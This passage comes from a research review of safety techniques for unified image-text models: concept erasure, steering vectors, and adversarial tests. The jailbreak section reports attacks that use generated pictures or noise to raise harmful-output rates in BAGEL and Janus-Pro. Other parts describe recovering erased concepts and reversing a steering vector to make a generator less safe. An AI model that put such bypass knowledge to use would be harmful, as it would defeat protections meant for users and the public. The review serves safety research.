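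Obliviate avoids this by having the frozen model generate one image of the concept and using that image's tokens as the context for both predictions. The trained model receives the same tokens, so it is also trained to steer away from an unwanted image after generating part of it.

Each ESD update affects the whole image at one stage of noise removal, whereas an image token covers only a small patch. Liquid showed no erasure after 40 steps when each update covered one token, but erasure was visible within 20 steps when each update covered every token in a picture. The order of drawing also matters. A diffusion method can skip erasure in the first few steps to preserve the layout, but in a model that draws from the top left, this would leave the top of the picture without erasure.

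The loss also has to compare probabilities instead of noise. A simple version picks the most likely code in the target and trains the model to predict it. In the toy example, this would demand pale sky every time, although night sky or gravel would also be acceptable. Obliviate matches the whole distribution instead:

L = (1/N) Σₖ Σᵥ p_target(v) log[p_target(v) / p_new(v)]

The outer sum covers the picture's N tokens, and p_new is the trained model's probability at position k, given the concept's name and the same earlier tokens. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree.

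On Liquid, both losses removed most of the nudity, but training on single codes harmed other pictures more than training on the whole distribution did. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of a reference set, and lower is better. Liquid's FID was 14.2 before erasure, 15.4 after training on the whole distribution and 23.2 after training on single codes.

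Nothing in Obliviate's loss is specific to images, so a developer could apply the same formula to text. Shakibania and colleagues argue that unlearning methods from language models don't transfer easily to images, because an image can have thousands of tokens that only make sense together. They may be right, but they don't test this claim, since their comparisons don't include any unlearning method from language models, such as RMU.

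### Results on unified models

EAR, an earlier method by Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), addresses the same difficulties differently. They first tried applying ESD to random patches of Janus-Pro's images, but parts of the images became incoherent, and a model trained to erase "nudity" still responded to "naked".

EAR therefore trains on pairs of prompts, one containing the concept and the other a harmless replacement. It divides the picture into windows of neighbouring tokens, and the loss for a window W is

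L_W = Σ ‖h_new − h_replacement‖², summed over the tokens in W

The vector h_new is the trained model's internal state just before it predicts a token, when the prompt contains the concept. The other vector comes from the frozen model, given the replacement prompt. EAR skips any window whose loss is below 0.05, on the assumption that this part of the picture has little to do with the concept. Fan and colleagues also describe the loss as cross-entropy and give an ESD-style target that pushes the model away from the concept, but their printed loss formula only pulls it towards the replacement.

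They trained five layers of Janus-Pro's backbone for 50 steps per concept.

| Concept | Pictures showing it, before | Pictures showing it, after | FID before | FID after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nudity | 57.7% | 24.8% | 25.4 | 50.4 |
| Church | 100% | 11% | 25.4 | 29.6 |
| Van Gogh's style | 100% | 8% | 25.4 | 32.3 |

EAR worked well on churches and Van Gogh, with a moderate loss of image quality. On nudity, it removed just over half of the unwanted pictures and doubled the FID. The nudity prompts were mostly indirect, and for some of them Janus-Pro produced the same picture of a blue sky above a dark silhouette before and after erasure. Fan and colleagues think it didn't understand those prompts. If so, some of its apparent safety comes from misunderstanding prompts, just as some of the diffusion models' apparent safety in the benchmarks came from producing broken pictures.

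Shakibania and colleagues tested Obliviate on Liquid, Janus-Pro and Emu3-Gen, the version of Emu3 that makes images. The table shows how often automatic detectors found the unwanted content before and after erasure.

| Model | Nudity | Gore | Coca-Cola logo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liquid | 45.8% → 3.7% | 87.7% → 39.1% | 94.6% → 5.2% |
| Emu3-Gen | 45.9% → 5.0% | 86.9% → 56.8% | 98.7% → 4.1% |
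| Janus-Pro | 62.1% → 18.1% | 94.7% → 77.8% | 87.8% → 0.2% |

The cost to other pictures was fairly small. The largest rise in FID was about 4 points, for gore on Emu3-Gen, and Janus-Pro's FID fell slightly after the erasure of nudity and of the logo. (These FIDs use a different reference set from Fan and colleagues', so the same original Janus-Pro scores 12.4 here and 25.4 there.)

Gore was much harder to remove than the logo. Part of the gap may come from the detector, which also flags other inappropriate content, but Janus-Pro evidently still generated a lot of gore.

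In the same tests, EAR on Janus-Pro reduced nudity to 28.3 per cent but raised the FID from 12.4 to 31.6, which agrees with Fan and colleagues' finding that it greatly reduces image quality. It hardly affected gore (88.1 per cent) or the logo (85.6 per cent). EAR needs a different window length for each concept, from 24 tokens for Van Gogh to 100 for nudity, so unsuitable settings might explain some of these results.

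All these Janus-Pro results come from its ordinary image mode, where written refusals failed to prevent pictures of feet.

But the results depend heavily on how the developer words the concept. On Emu3-Gen, training with "Coca-Cola logo" left the logo in 4 per cent of pictures, whereas training with a description of white script on a red background left it in 91 per cent. For nudity, the longer wording worked better. Training with the single word "nudity" left nudity in an average of 28 per cent of pictures across four test sets, whereas training with a longer list of related terms left it in 5 per cent.

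The training therefore seems to stop particular words from producing a picture, but other words may still produce it. The sample test prompts for Coca-Cola all name the brand, so they don't test whether a model would still draw the logo from a description after erasure.

Erasing several things at once is also difficult. Shakibania and colleagues trained a separate set of added weights for each of five object classes and merged them into Janus-Pro. With one or two classes, the detector found none of the erased objects. With five, it found them in 48 per cent of pictures, and a score for combining objects and properties correctly fell from 79 to about 75. A safety team would probably need to erase far more than five things.

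### Where a next-scale model decides what to draw

Infinity is a next-scale generator that only makes images, so it isn't a unified model. It predicts each token as a string of bits. *Closing the Safety Gap* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that diffusion-style erasure made the 2-billion-parameter version collapse, because small errors at coarse scales grew at finer ones.

Their remedy also controls the context during training by giving the model tokens from a harmless picture, such as one of a wooden cabin in a forest instead of a wooden church. The original model generates this picture from a matching prompt. Obliviate instead uses tokens from the unwanted picture as context. Zhong and colleagues found that using unwanted tokens reduced the collapse on Infinity but didn't prevent it.

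With the harmless context in place, the researchers tried the losses of several diffusion methods, which failed for different reasons. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates new weights for the layers that read the prompt, without any training. It had almost no effect, which they attribute to Infinity's text encoder and transformer being insensitive to small changes in word vectors. Forget-Me-Not (FMN) reduces the model's attention to the concept's words. It removed most of the nudity but left blocks of colour and other visible faults, and the number of ordinary body parts, such as feet, that a detector found fell from 112 to 8.

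One version of the Ablating Concepts method trains a diffusion model to predict random noise for the unwanted prompt. Infinity doesn't predict noise, and this training destroyed its ability to generate images from text, so the researchers had to use a different target.

After ESD erased churches, a classifier found them in only about 4 per cent of pictures. But the classifier's accuracy on other objects also fell, from 76 per cent to between 50 and 58 per cent. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the subtraction in ESD's formula, which works on predicted noise but often corrupts the picture when applied to predicted bits.

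S-VARE uses a cross-entropy loss on the bits and skips any token with fewer than a quarter of its bits wrong. Infinity was originally trained to correct errors of about that size, so these tokens need no further change. A second loss keeps the model's predictions for harmless prompts close to the original ones.

After erasure, the share of pictures showing churches fell from 94.2 to 4.4 per cent, and the share in Van Gogh's style fell from 76.0 to 8.2 per cent. Accuracy on other objects stayed at about 76 per cent. The number of exposed sensitive body parts fell from 158 to 5, but the number of ordinary ones also fell, from 112 to 57. The FID rose by less than 2 points from 31.1.

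In *SACE*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that erasure should target only the first scale, where a single token represents the whole image. They measured how much new attention the word "nude" received at each scale in the 8-billion-parameter version of Infinity. It was highest at the first scale, close to zero at the next three, and about a ten-thousandth of the first-scale level after that.

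They conclude from this that the first scale determines what the picture will show and later scales fill in detail. But they plot the measurement for one prompt, and attention shows where a model uses a word, not how much the word affects the picture.

SACE's loss has three parts. At the first scale, one part moves the scores for the unwanted prompt towards those for a neutral prompt, and another penalises predictions that are spread too evenly, since sampling from them would be close to random. The last part keeps predictions for neutral prompts close to the original ones at the next three scales.

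Adversarial prompts for nudity succeeded 67 per cent of the time on the original model, 45 per cent after erasure at the first scale and 52 per cent after erasure at all scales. The better result for the first scale is partly due to the design of the comparison, because the preservation loss works against erasure at the next three scales.

On ordinary prompts, SACE reduced the share of pictures that people judged to show nudity from 97.7 to 17.5 per cent, and the share judged to show Van Gogh's style from 64 to 8 per cent. Churches still appeared in 65 per cent of pictures, down from 97 per cent, and accuracy on other objects fell from 73 to 68 per cent. The FID was slightly better than the original model's 25.3 in every case.

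The two Infinity studies disagree sharply about the same methods. The table shows how often a classifier still found a church.

| Method | Zhong and colleagues, 2 billion parameters | Yang and colleagues, 8 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No erasure | 94.2% | 97.0% |
| UCE | 92.8% | 95.0% |
| FMN | 12.2% | 88.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.8% | 93.0% |
| S-VARE | 4.4% | 88.0% |
| SACE | not tested | 65.0% |

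Yang and colleagues report that S-VARE's code wasn't public when they ran their tests, so they rebuilt the method for the larger model. A fault in the rebuild or the larger model itself could explain its poor result. But ESD-x and FMN also did far worse in their tests, which applied these methods only at the first scale, than in those by Zhong and colleagues, which applied them at every scale. If the first scale determined whether a picture contains a church, restricting ESD-x to that scale shouldn't have made it nearly useless. The models and training settings differ too much for this comparison to refute the idea, but it makes the idea less convincing as a general rule.

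Neither study includes video, nor do the studies of EAR and Obliviate, although Emu3 can generate it and Yang and colleagues mention a video model related to Infinity. Training on complete outputs would take much more computation for video, because a clip usually needs far more tokens than a picture. The harm in a video may also lie in an action that no single frame shows, which a detector for still pictures would miss.

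### Whether erased concepts stay erased

Gandikota and colleagues claimed that nobody could get around ESD, even with access to the model's weights. Later that year, *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) tested seven methods, including ESD, and recovered erased concepts from all of them without changing any weights.

For ten kinds of object, a classifier recognised the object in 78 per cent of pictures from the original model, 0.2 per cent after ESD and 60 per cent after recovery. To check whether their technique was teaching the models something new, the researchers also tried it on concepts that a model had rarely or never seen in training. It worked much worse on these, so most of the knowledge must have survived erasure. They conclude that the erasure methods act mainly as filters on the prompt. Liu, Zhang and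 colleagues (2025), in *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back*, later tested ten unlearning methods on diffusion models and again recovered erased content.

The studies of token-based methods report no comparable test. Fan and colleagues used a fixed set of indirect prompts, and the other three teams used collections of adversarial prompts written by other researchers for diffusion models. Obliviate reduced nudity in Liquid's pictures from 91.6 to 3.2 per cent on one of these collections, Ring-A-Bell. S-VARE reduced nudity on the same collection from 75.9 to 7.4 per cent in its developers' tests, but when Yang and colleagues rebuilt S-VARE, the rate was 69 per cent, slightly above the 67 per cent of their unmodified model.

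A low score on a fixed collection of prompts is encouraging, but an attacker would adapt the prompts to the erased model. Some collections are also weak tests. Before any erasure, only about a fifth of the prompts in MMA-Diffusion, another collection, made Liquid produce nudity. Shakibania and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work, and the two Infinity teams note that nobody has yet built a set of attacks for next-scale models.

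Token-based models may have the same weakness, because Obliviate applies ESD's rule to new outputs, and its results with Coca-Cola show that erasing one description of a thing can leave another intact. Training on whole pictures might remove more of the underlying knowledge than ESD does, but only an adaptive test could show that. The original weights of Liquid, Emu3 and Janus-Pro are public, so erasure can protect only the copies a developer controls.

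### Recognising what a model can no longer draw

Unlike a pure image generator, a unified model uses the same backbone to generate images, interpret images and write text. EAR changes the backbone's weights directly, and Obliviate trains added weights throughout most of the backbone in Liquid and Janus-Pro. Either method could therefore change what the model writes about the erased concept, or how well it writes in general.

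The only relevant measurement in these studies comes from Shakibania and colleagues' experiment with object classes. They ran POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects appear in a picture. Janus-Pro scored 87.8 before erasure and about 87.5 afterwards, so its general ability to recognise objects was intact. The result doesn't show whether it could still recognise the erased objects, which included parachutes and a fish called a tench. Neither Fan and colleagues nor Shakibania and colleagues report scores for text-only tasks.

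Researchers could easily test this by showing the erased Janus-Pro a photograph of a tench and asking what it is, then asking for a written description of the fish without a photograph. The test would be less informative for Emu3, because erasing a concept from Emu3-Gen doesn't change the separate question-answering version.

Keeping the ability to recognise an erased concept is often useful. A model that no longer recognises gore, for example, can't refuse a request for it or check its own pictures for it. But if the erased concept is a private person's face, a developer may want the model to be unable to identify or draw the person.

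Earlier experiments suggest that much of the model's understanding would survive erasure. Editing a model's knowledge through text seldom changed the pictures it drew, and teaching Janus-Pro to draw new subjects hardly affected its answers to questions about pictures. But those experiments added or replaced knowledge, and removing it might work differently.

If a model still understands an erased concept, erasure may offer less protection when the model reasons in text before it draws. Reasoning in text helped BAGEL draw things it couldn't draw directly from the request. A model that has lost the link between a name and a picture might likewise describe the thing in other words and then draw it from that description.

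## Experiments with steering vectors

Unlike concept erasure, steering doesn't change a model's weights, so a developer can adjust its strength or switch it off. Safety researchers use it to try to make a model refuse in text instead of producing an image, or to make the image safer. Most refusal experiments use models that produce only text, and most experiments on image content use models that produce only images, so there is little direct evidence about unified models.

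### Computing and adding a vector

Suppose a model's activation at the end of a request consists of two numbers. Two harmful requests that the model refuses give (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average (5, 2). Two harmless requests that it answers give (0, 3) and (2, 1), which average (1, 2). The refusal direction is the difference between the averages:

v = (5, 2) − (1, 2) = (4, 0)

The second number varies within each group but has the same average in both, so it drops out.

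A disguised harmful request gives (2, 5), which is about 3.2 from the harmless average and 4.2 from the refused one, so the model will probably answer. Adding half the vector gives (2, 5) + 0.5 × (4, 0) = (4, 5), which swaps the two distances and makes a refusal more likely. But the same addition moves a typical harmless request from (1, 2) to (3, 2), halfway to the refused average. A fixed vector affects every request, so developers also have to decide when to add it and how strongly.

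Content steering uses the same arithmetic with different examples. One prompt in a pair might describe a man lying on a pavement, and the other a bloodied corpse in the same place. Subtracting the unsafe activations from the safe ones and averaging over many such pairs gives a vector that points away from harmful content and need not be related to refusal.

### Refusal directions from text

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested whether a refusal direction computed from text alone would make models refuse harmful pictures and videos. They computed the direction from two existing sets of written instructions, one malicious and one ordinary. The five models they used take pictures as input and reply in text.

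They started with a simple formula, in which d is the refusal direction scaled to length 1:

h′ = h + α(h · d)d

The product h · d measures how far the activation already points towards refusal, so the formula amplifies any tendency to refuse. In most layers of the first three models examined, it led to more refusals of harmful pictures than of harmless ones. However, applying it in one layer of Google's Gemma 3 made the model refuse 96.4 per cent of the harmless pictures.

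This happened because adding any picture to a request, harmful or not, moved the activation towards refusal. In the example above, where d is (1, 0), a harmless photograph might give (6, 9) and a harmful one (8, 9). The first number is large for both, so the formula pushes both towards refusal.

D'Incà and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the model's average activation on meaningless images of random colours. If that average is (7, 9), the harmless photograph's activation becomes (−1, 0) and the harmful one's becomes (1, 0). Their method, MARS, steers only when the corrected signal is positive, so it does not steer on the harmless photograph.

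MARS also sets the steering strength automatically. It moves the activation along d by the distance to the nearer of two text averages, one for refused requests and one for accepted requests. The step's length doesn't depend on how positive the signal is, so a harmless picture with a barely positive signal still gets the full step. MARS applies the step in one chosen layer while the model produces the first token of its reply.

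The experiments used three safety benchmarks and two tests of general ability. The table shows refusal rates before and after steering for two of the safety benchmarks. In one, the models had to caption harmful and harmless pictures. The other paired harmful videos with innocent-looking questions.

| Model | Harmful pictures | Harmless pictures | Harmful videos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | not tested |
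| Molmo2 | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 28.8% → 69.2% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 4.7% → 11.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 28.8% → 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 26.2% → 78.2% |

A steering vector derived only from text raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate on harmful videos by 59.4 percentage points, to about three times the original rate. The correction was essential for some models. Without it, Molmo2 refused 99.2 per cent of the harmless pictures and InternVL 3.5 refused 63.9 per cent.

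Even with the text direction, InternVL 3.5 refused few of the harmful videos. A rival method that trains a safety classifier on multimodal data raised its refusal rate to 76.9 per cent, so the model was capable of refusing them. Qwen3.5 became much safer but less useful, and its score on one test of general ability fell from 50.8 to 38.2 per cent.

These refusal rates measure how often replies contain stock phrases such as "I am sorry", regardless of what follows. On the third safety benchmark, InternVL 3.5 refused 88.3 per cent of harmful requests after steering, but a separate classifier rated only 79.8 per cent of its replies safe. At least 8.5 per cent of the replies therefore contained a refusal phrase but were rated unsafe.

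Other studies find that the effect of a refusal direction depends on the model and on the refusals used to compute it. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that adding refusal directions to text models generally increased refusals, most strongly in Llama models. A direction computed from refusals about missing knowledge made the models more likely to say they didn't know, while one computed from safety refusals made them more likely to mention safety.

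In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) computed a steering vector from questions that couldn't be answered from a picture. Adding it increased refusals less than further training did, but it worked with several instructions and didn't make the models refuse answerable questions indiscriminately.

MARS acts on the first token of the reply, so it could in principle make a unified model less likely to start an image after a harmful request, though not when the start-of-image token is already in place. It also depends on the backbone having a usable refusal direction. BAGEL may not have one, since it rarely opens with a refusal. A refusal direction from Qwen2.5, BAGEL's original backbone, might still work in BAGEL, but none of these studies tested that.

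Results from models that output only text may also not carry over to unified models. *The Narrow Gate* reports that models trained from scratch to generate both text and images keep text and image activations further apart. They also tend to pass visual information to the text tokens through a single token after the image, whereas models that output only text spread it over many image tokens.

### Restoring a refusal that went missing

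MARS strengthens refusals in general. Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, looked at what changes inside a model when rewording a request removes a particular refusal. They gave Qwen3.5-VL-27B a harmful claim in three forms: as a statement, as a question, and as a question followed by "Yes". The third form endorses the claim as clearly as the first. (They also tried a similar trick on commercial image generators, but the activation experiments used only text.)

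Across 108 sets of prompts, the model refused 29.6 per cent of the statements, 8.3 per cent of the questions and 19.4 per cent of the questions with "Yes". In 13 sets, it refused the statement but neither of the other forms. For each of these, the researchers recorded the activations at the last 21 token positions in layer 52 of 64, and calculated what was missing from the third form:

m = z(statement) − z(question with "Yes")

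Adding m brought back the refusal in 12 of the 13 cases. Because z(question with "Yes") + m is exactly z(statement), the experiment replaced part of the model's internal state with the state from a prompt it had refused. The result shows that this part of the state can determine whether the model refuses, but it doesn't provide a vector that can be used on new requests.

The researchers then split m into two parts, one along the direction the activations had moved when the statement became a question and one perpendicular to it. The first part alone restored 11 of the 13 refusals, and the second restored none. When they removed the first part's overlap with a refusal direction computed from other prompts, it stopped working in all but one case. On 105 further examples, adding "Yes" reversed about 63 per cent of the drop in the refusal signal caused by the question. The model seems to have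 registered the endorsement without fully regaining its tendency to refuse.

A more practical test used the average of the 13 differences as one fixed vector. This vector restored refusal in 11 of 15 new cases, while random vectors of the same size restored it in at most two. It also caused 2 new refusals among 26 harmless requests that the model had been answering. The researchers had chosen those requests based on the model's earlier behaviour, so the rate of wrong refusals in ordinary use could be quite different.

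### Moving a safety vector into an image generator

In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) tested whether a safety vector from a language model could steer content in a separate image or video generator. They computed vectors in Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen3.5 from 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts covering hate, violence, sexual content, illegal activity, humiliation and disturbing scenes. They averaged each prompt's final-layer activations over all tokens, then averaged the safe-minus-unsafe differences across the pairs to get the vector v_s.

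They couldn't simply copy this vector, because another model may have a different number of activations and use them differently. They therefore ran 27,000 harmless texts through both the language model and the generator's text encoder, the network that reads the prompt, and fitted a mapping T from one set of activations to the other. The vector for the generator is

v_t = β‖v_s‖ × T(v_s) / ‖T(v_s)‖

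The fraction gives the mapped vector a length of 1, and ‖v_s‖ restores its original length. The factor β uses the ratio of typical activation lengths in the two models to correct for scale. The method adds αv_t to the activation of every prompt token as the generator reads the prompt.

Suppose v_s is (−4, 0), the mapping is a quarter turn, and the generator's activations are typically twice as long as the language model's. The turn gives (0, −4), and doubling its length gives v_t = (0, −8). With α = 0.5, the method would add (0, −4) to a token's activation, changing it from (3, 7) to (3, 3). The method needs no harmful examples from the generator, which helps developers who can't collect or handle them.

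The researchers compared three mappings: a rotation, a more flexible linear mapping called ridge regression, and a small neural network. They tested the vectors on 4,703 prompts for inappropriate pictures. The table shows the share of pictures that either of two detectors flagged, followed by the FID on harmless captions (lower is better for both). Both Llama columns use vectors from Llama 3.1.

| Generator | No steering | Random vector | Generator's own vector | Llama, ridge | Llama, rotation |
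| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flux1-Schnell | 30.7%, 29.2 | 28.1%, 31.8 | 8.5%, 35.3 | 11.0%, 35.5 | 3.8%, 34.4 |
| Flux1-Dev | 28.6%, 34.5 | 29.9%, 36.6 | 9.6%, 43.5 | 12.4%, 42.4 | 3.5%, 49.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4%, 31.5 | 22.2%, 42.1 | 16.3%, 34.6 | 17.1%, 33.9 | 8.7%, 43.1 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4%, 31.7 | 17.1%, 45.8 | 9.1%, 42.1 | 10.5%, 42.2 | 0.2%, 73.5 |

With ridge regression, the borrowed vectors worked almost as well as vectors computed from harmful prompts in the generator itself. The Flux results are the most convincing, because a random vector made almost no difference there. On Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, random vectors removed more than 40 per cent of the unsafe pictures but greatly reduced image quality, so some of the apparent safety on those two models may come from this damage. The ridge vector still produced fewer unsafe pictures than the random one on both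 models, with better quality.

The rotation removed more unsafe content than the other methods but often reduced image quality more. On Z-Image-Turbo, only 0.2 per cent of pictures were unsafe, but the FID more than doubled. A score for how well pictures matched harmless captions also fell, from 0.319 to 0.249. On Flux1-Schnell, that score fell only from 0.319 to 0.308.

Vectors from Mistral and Qwen3.5 also worked, and using larger language models brought no clear benefit. Separate vectors for each category gave a better balance between safety and fidelity when the system knew the prompt's category. The experiment took the category from the benchmark's labels, but a real system would have to infer it.

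For video, Poppi and colleagues applied the same method to Wan2.2, using 286 harmful prompts. With a Llama vector and the rotation, the attack success rate fell from about 75 per cent at α = −3 to about 7 per cent at α = 5. This drop overstates the improvement over the unsteered model, because a negative α pushes the model towards unsafe content. The result also shows that anyone who controls the vector could make the generator less safe by reversing the vector's sign. Steering had little overall effect on how well videos matched harmless prompts, and the match was best at moderate strengths. However, the detectors checked only four still frames from each video, so they could miss harmful movement.

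All these experiments steer the text encoder, not image tokens. The encoders are language models, so the vector moves from one language model to another. The image changes because the generator receives an altered version of the request. This counts as transfer of the component, with the help of a mapping, but only as far as the conditioning pathway. It doesn't show that the network that generates the image represents safety the way the language model does.

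The vector may also have worked better than many knowledge edits because of where it enters. The effects of those edits were often weak by the time they reached the image generator. Poppi and colleagues add their vector to the signal at the end of the pathway to the generator and can make it as strong as they like.

### Whether steering the text encoder is enough

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) compared steering on the text side, on the image side and on both. They also created the prompt pairs that Poppi and colleagues used. Their method, Conditioned Activation Transport, replaces the fixed vector with a small network T that learns how to move an unsafe activation towards a safe one:

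z′ = z + α · C(z̄) · (T(z̄) − z̄)

Here z̄ is the average activation over all tokens at one layer. The gate C(z̄) is 1 if that average resembles those of unsafe prompts and 0 otherwise, so the method can leave harmless requests unchanged. The researchers tested it on Z-Image, a diffusion model, and on Infinity, the next-scale generator from the concept-erasure experiments. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts that produced unsafe pictures.

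| Model | No steering | Text side only | Image side only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z-Image | 33.9% | 2.2% | 35.7% | 7.0% |
| Infinity | 31.7% | 30.4% | 33.0% | 4.8% |

Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that steering has to cover both sides, but their results support this only for Infinity. On Z-Image, steering the text side alone worked best. The test set contained about 230 prompts, so the difference between 2.2 and 7.0 per cent is only 11 pictures. Still, Poppi and colleagues also made Z-Image much safer by steering its text encoder.

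It remains unclear why text steering did so little on Infinity, a model Poppi and colleagues didn't test. The steering may have been too weak. The comparison used the strength and gate that worked best for steering both sides, with no reported adjustment for the text side alone. Poppi and colleagues used no gate and tried several strengths.

Infinity's design may also matter, since Zhong and colleagues attributed the failure of UCE to the model's insensitivity to small changes in word vectors. Steering the text side more strongly might overcome this. It's harder to explain why steering only the image side also failed, although Chrabąszcz and colleagues suggest that the unchanged text kept pulling the image back towards the request.

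A simple fixed vector worked better on Infinity than the paper's overall argument suggests. Added on both sides, it reduced unsafe pictures from 31.7 to 12.2 per cent and barely changed the match with harmless captions, which went from 0.33 to 0.32. Another linear method eliminated unsafe pictures, but its output was essentially noise, so its match score was 0.07. Conditioned Activation Transport did better than either, with 4.8 per cent unsafe pictures and a match score of 0.32.

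*Steering Fields* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the steering direction while the picture forms, for the diffusion-type generators FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The method suppressed explicit content on two sets of adversarial prompts, and pictures for harmless prompts matched their captions as well as before.

### Steering image tokens in a unified model

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) tested transfer of the component more directly in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*. They used three unified models, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, which predict text and image tokens with the same weights. They computed a vector from text and added it, without any mapping, to the activations of image tokens during image generation. They also did the reverse, adding vectors computed from images during text generation.

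They studied eight everyday contrasts, such as happy and sad, clean and dirty, or large and small. For each text vector, they used 100 pairs of short sentences, for example "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Another AI model then compared steered and unsteered outputs without knowing which was which. To measure transfer into pictures, the researchers divided the success of a text vector by that of a vector computed from pictures:

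recovery = success of text vector on pictures / success of picture vector on pictures

If the text vector succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the picture vector 75 per cent, recovery is 0.8 (60/75). The actual measure uses success rates averaged over a range of steering strengths.

In UniAR's middle layers, text vectors had on average 84 per cent of the effect that picture vectors had on pictures. The averages for Emu3.5 and Liquid were above 100 per cent, mainly because picture vectors worked poorly in those models. Text vectors steered pictures well for nearly every contrast, but almost never changed left to right. In UniAR, picture coherence was still about 90 per cent of normal at a steering strength that achieved over 90 per cent of the maximum effect.

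These results are more encouraging than those from knowledge editing, but the two are compatible. After an edit, the model has to use the new fact on its own when it generates an image, whereas steering adds the concept directly to each image token.

The activations also suggest why the correction in MARS works. In UniAR's middle layers, the average activation for happy pictures was more than ten times closer to the average for sad pictures than to the average for happy sentences, so pictures and sentences occupy separate regions. But the step from sad to happy pointed in a partly similar direction in both regions, with a cosine similarity of 0.47 (1 means the same direction, and unrelated directions score near 0). MARS subtracts the average activation of meaningless pictures, which removes much of the distance between the regions but keeps the direction from sad to happy.

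Sharing weights may not be necessary for this kind of transfer. Zeng and colleagues report that Wang and Li (2026) also used text vectors to steer images in BAGEL, which generates images with separate weights. In that study, vectors meant for images transferred poorly to text.

Some text vectors had side effects in pictures. One computed from formal and colloquial sentences changed people's clothes and the style of rooms. Another, computed from English sentences and their French translations, added mansard roofs and Art Nouveau posters and made people look more feminine. A safety vector could also change who appears in a picture, and a detector for nudity or gore wouldn't flag that change.

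None of the concepts in this study was harmful, and no published experiment appears to have used steering vectors on image tokens to make a unified model safer. The closest evidence comes from two models that only generate images. Conditioned Activation Transport made Infinity safer, and CRE did the same for LlamaGen.

For a direct test, researchers could compute a vector from safe and unsafe prompts in Liquid's backbone and add it only to the image tokens, after the start-of-image token is in place. They could then compare the images with those Liquid generates after erasure with Obliviate. A refusal direction would be a less natural choice once image generation has begun. It might still alter the image, but the experiments with formal and French sentences suggest the change would be hard to predict.

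## Adversarial tests of unified models

A jailbreak is a request designed to get past a model's safeguards. Jailbreak studies look for failures that ordinary harmful requests miss, so a high success rate shows a weakness exists, but not how often users would run into it. These studies can also test whether combining picture understanding and generation in one model creates weaknesses that neither ability has alone. Some researchers think it does, but most of their experiments can't distinguish such a weakness from ordinary failures of a language model.

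### Attacks in both directions

In *Unsafe by Reciprocity*, Wang and Huang (2026) attacked BAGEL and Janus-Pro, using the models' image generation to help elicit harmful text and their text abilities to help elicit harmful images. They argue that the close link between the image and text abilities is itself a structural weakness.

The tests for harmful text used 1,688 requests from five existing collections. The table shows success rates on two of these collections, including rates for a version of the attack without a picture.

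| Model and collection | Direct request | Attack without a picture | Full attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAGEL, AdvBench | 47.9% | 77.1% | 89.6% |
| BAGEL, SafeBench | 40.2% | 45.0% | 63.2% |
| Janus-Pro, AdvBench | 35.8% | 81.4% | 92.7% |
| Janus-Pro, SafeBench | 29.0% | 47.0% | 59.0% |

The full attack worked best against both models on all five collections, so the picture contributed to the attack. But on AdvBench, text alone produced about 70 per cent of the increase for BAGEL and 80 per cent for Janus-Pro. On SafeBench, it produced about 20 per cent for BAGEL and 60 per cent for Janus-Pro.

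The picture's effect may not depend on whether the model drew it. Adding random visual noise to the direct AdvBench requests raised the success rate from 35.8 to 53.5 per cent for Janus-Pro and from 47.9 to 55.8 per cent for BAGEL. Wang and Huang did not test pictures from a separate image generator, which would have shown whether the model's own pictures had a different effect.

Other models seem less sensitive to unrelated pictures. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) kept the harmful instruction the same while varying the picture. Most of the models they tested gave few harmful answers when the picture was harmless and unrelated to the instruction. The sensitivity to noise may therefore reflect weak safeguards in BAGEL and Janus-Pro.

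Wang and Huang tested 2,215 requests for sexual pictures and used three automatic judges to assess the results. The next table covers the most explicit requests.

| Judge | BAGEL, direct | BAGEL, attack | Janus-Pro, direct | Janus-Pro, attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images | 23.8% | 22.7% | 33.0% | 35.1% |
| NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts | 77.0% | 82.9% | 70.7% | 72.0% |
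| A vision-language model | 95.3% | 93.7% | 97.4% | 97.1% |

By the vision-language model's scoring, direct requests already succeeded 95 to 97 per cent of the time, so an attack could raise the rate very little. The judges' scores for the same pictures also differ widely, partly because the judges use different criteria. The vision-language model checks whether a picture matches a harmful label it has been given.

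The attack had a larger effect on a set of less explicit requests. NudeNet's rate rose from 12.8 to 42.3 per cent for BAGEL and from 6.6 to 25.4 per cent for Janus-Pro, although the vision-language model's rates rose by only 5 and 2 points. It's unclear what safeguard the attack defeated, since neither model normally refuses requests for pictures. The attack may just have changed what the models were asked to draw.

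The link between text and pictures can also make a model safer. When Janus-Pro wrote a plan before generating each picture, without an attack, all three judges recorded lower rates of harmful pictures on all three collections. On the most explicit requests, the share of pictures flagged by NudeNet fell from 70.7 to 47.8 per cent. BAGEL's rates fell in only five of the nine comparisons. Wang and Huang found that the plans tended to use more neutral wording than the requests.

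### Harm from text and pictures together

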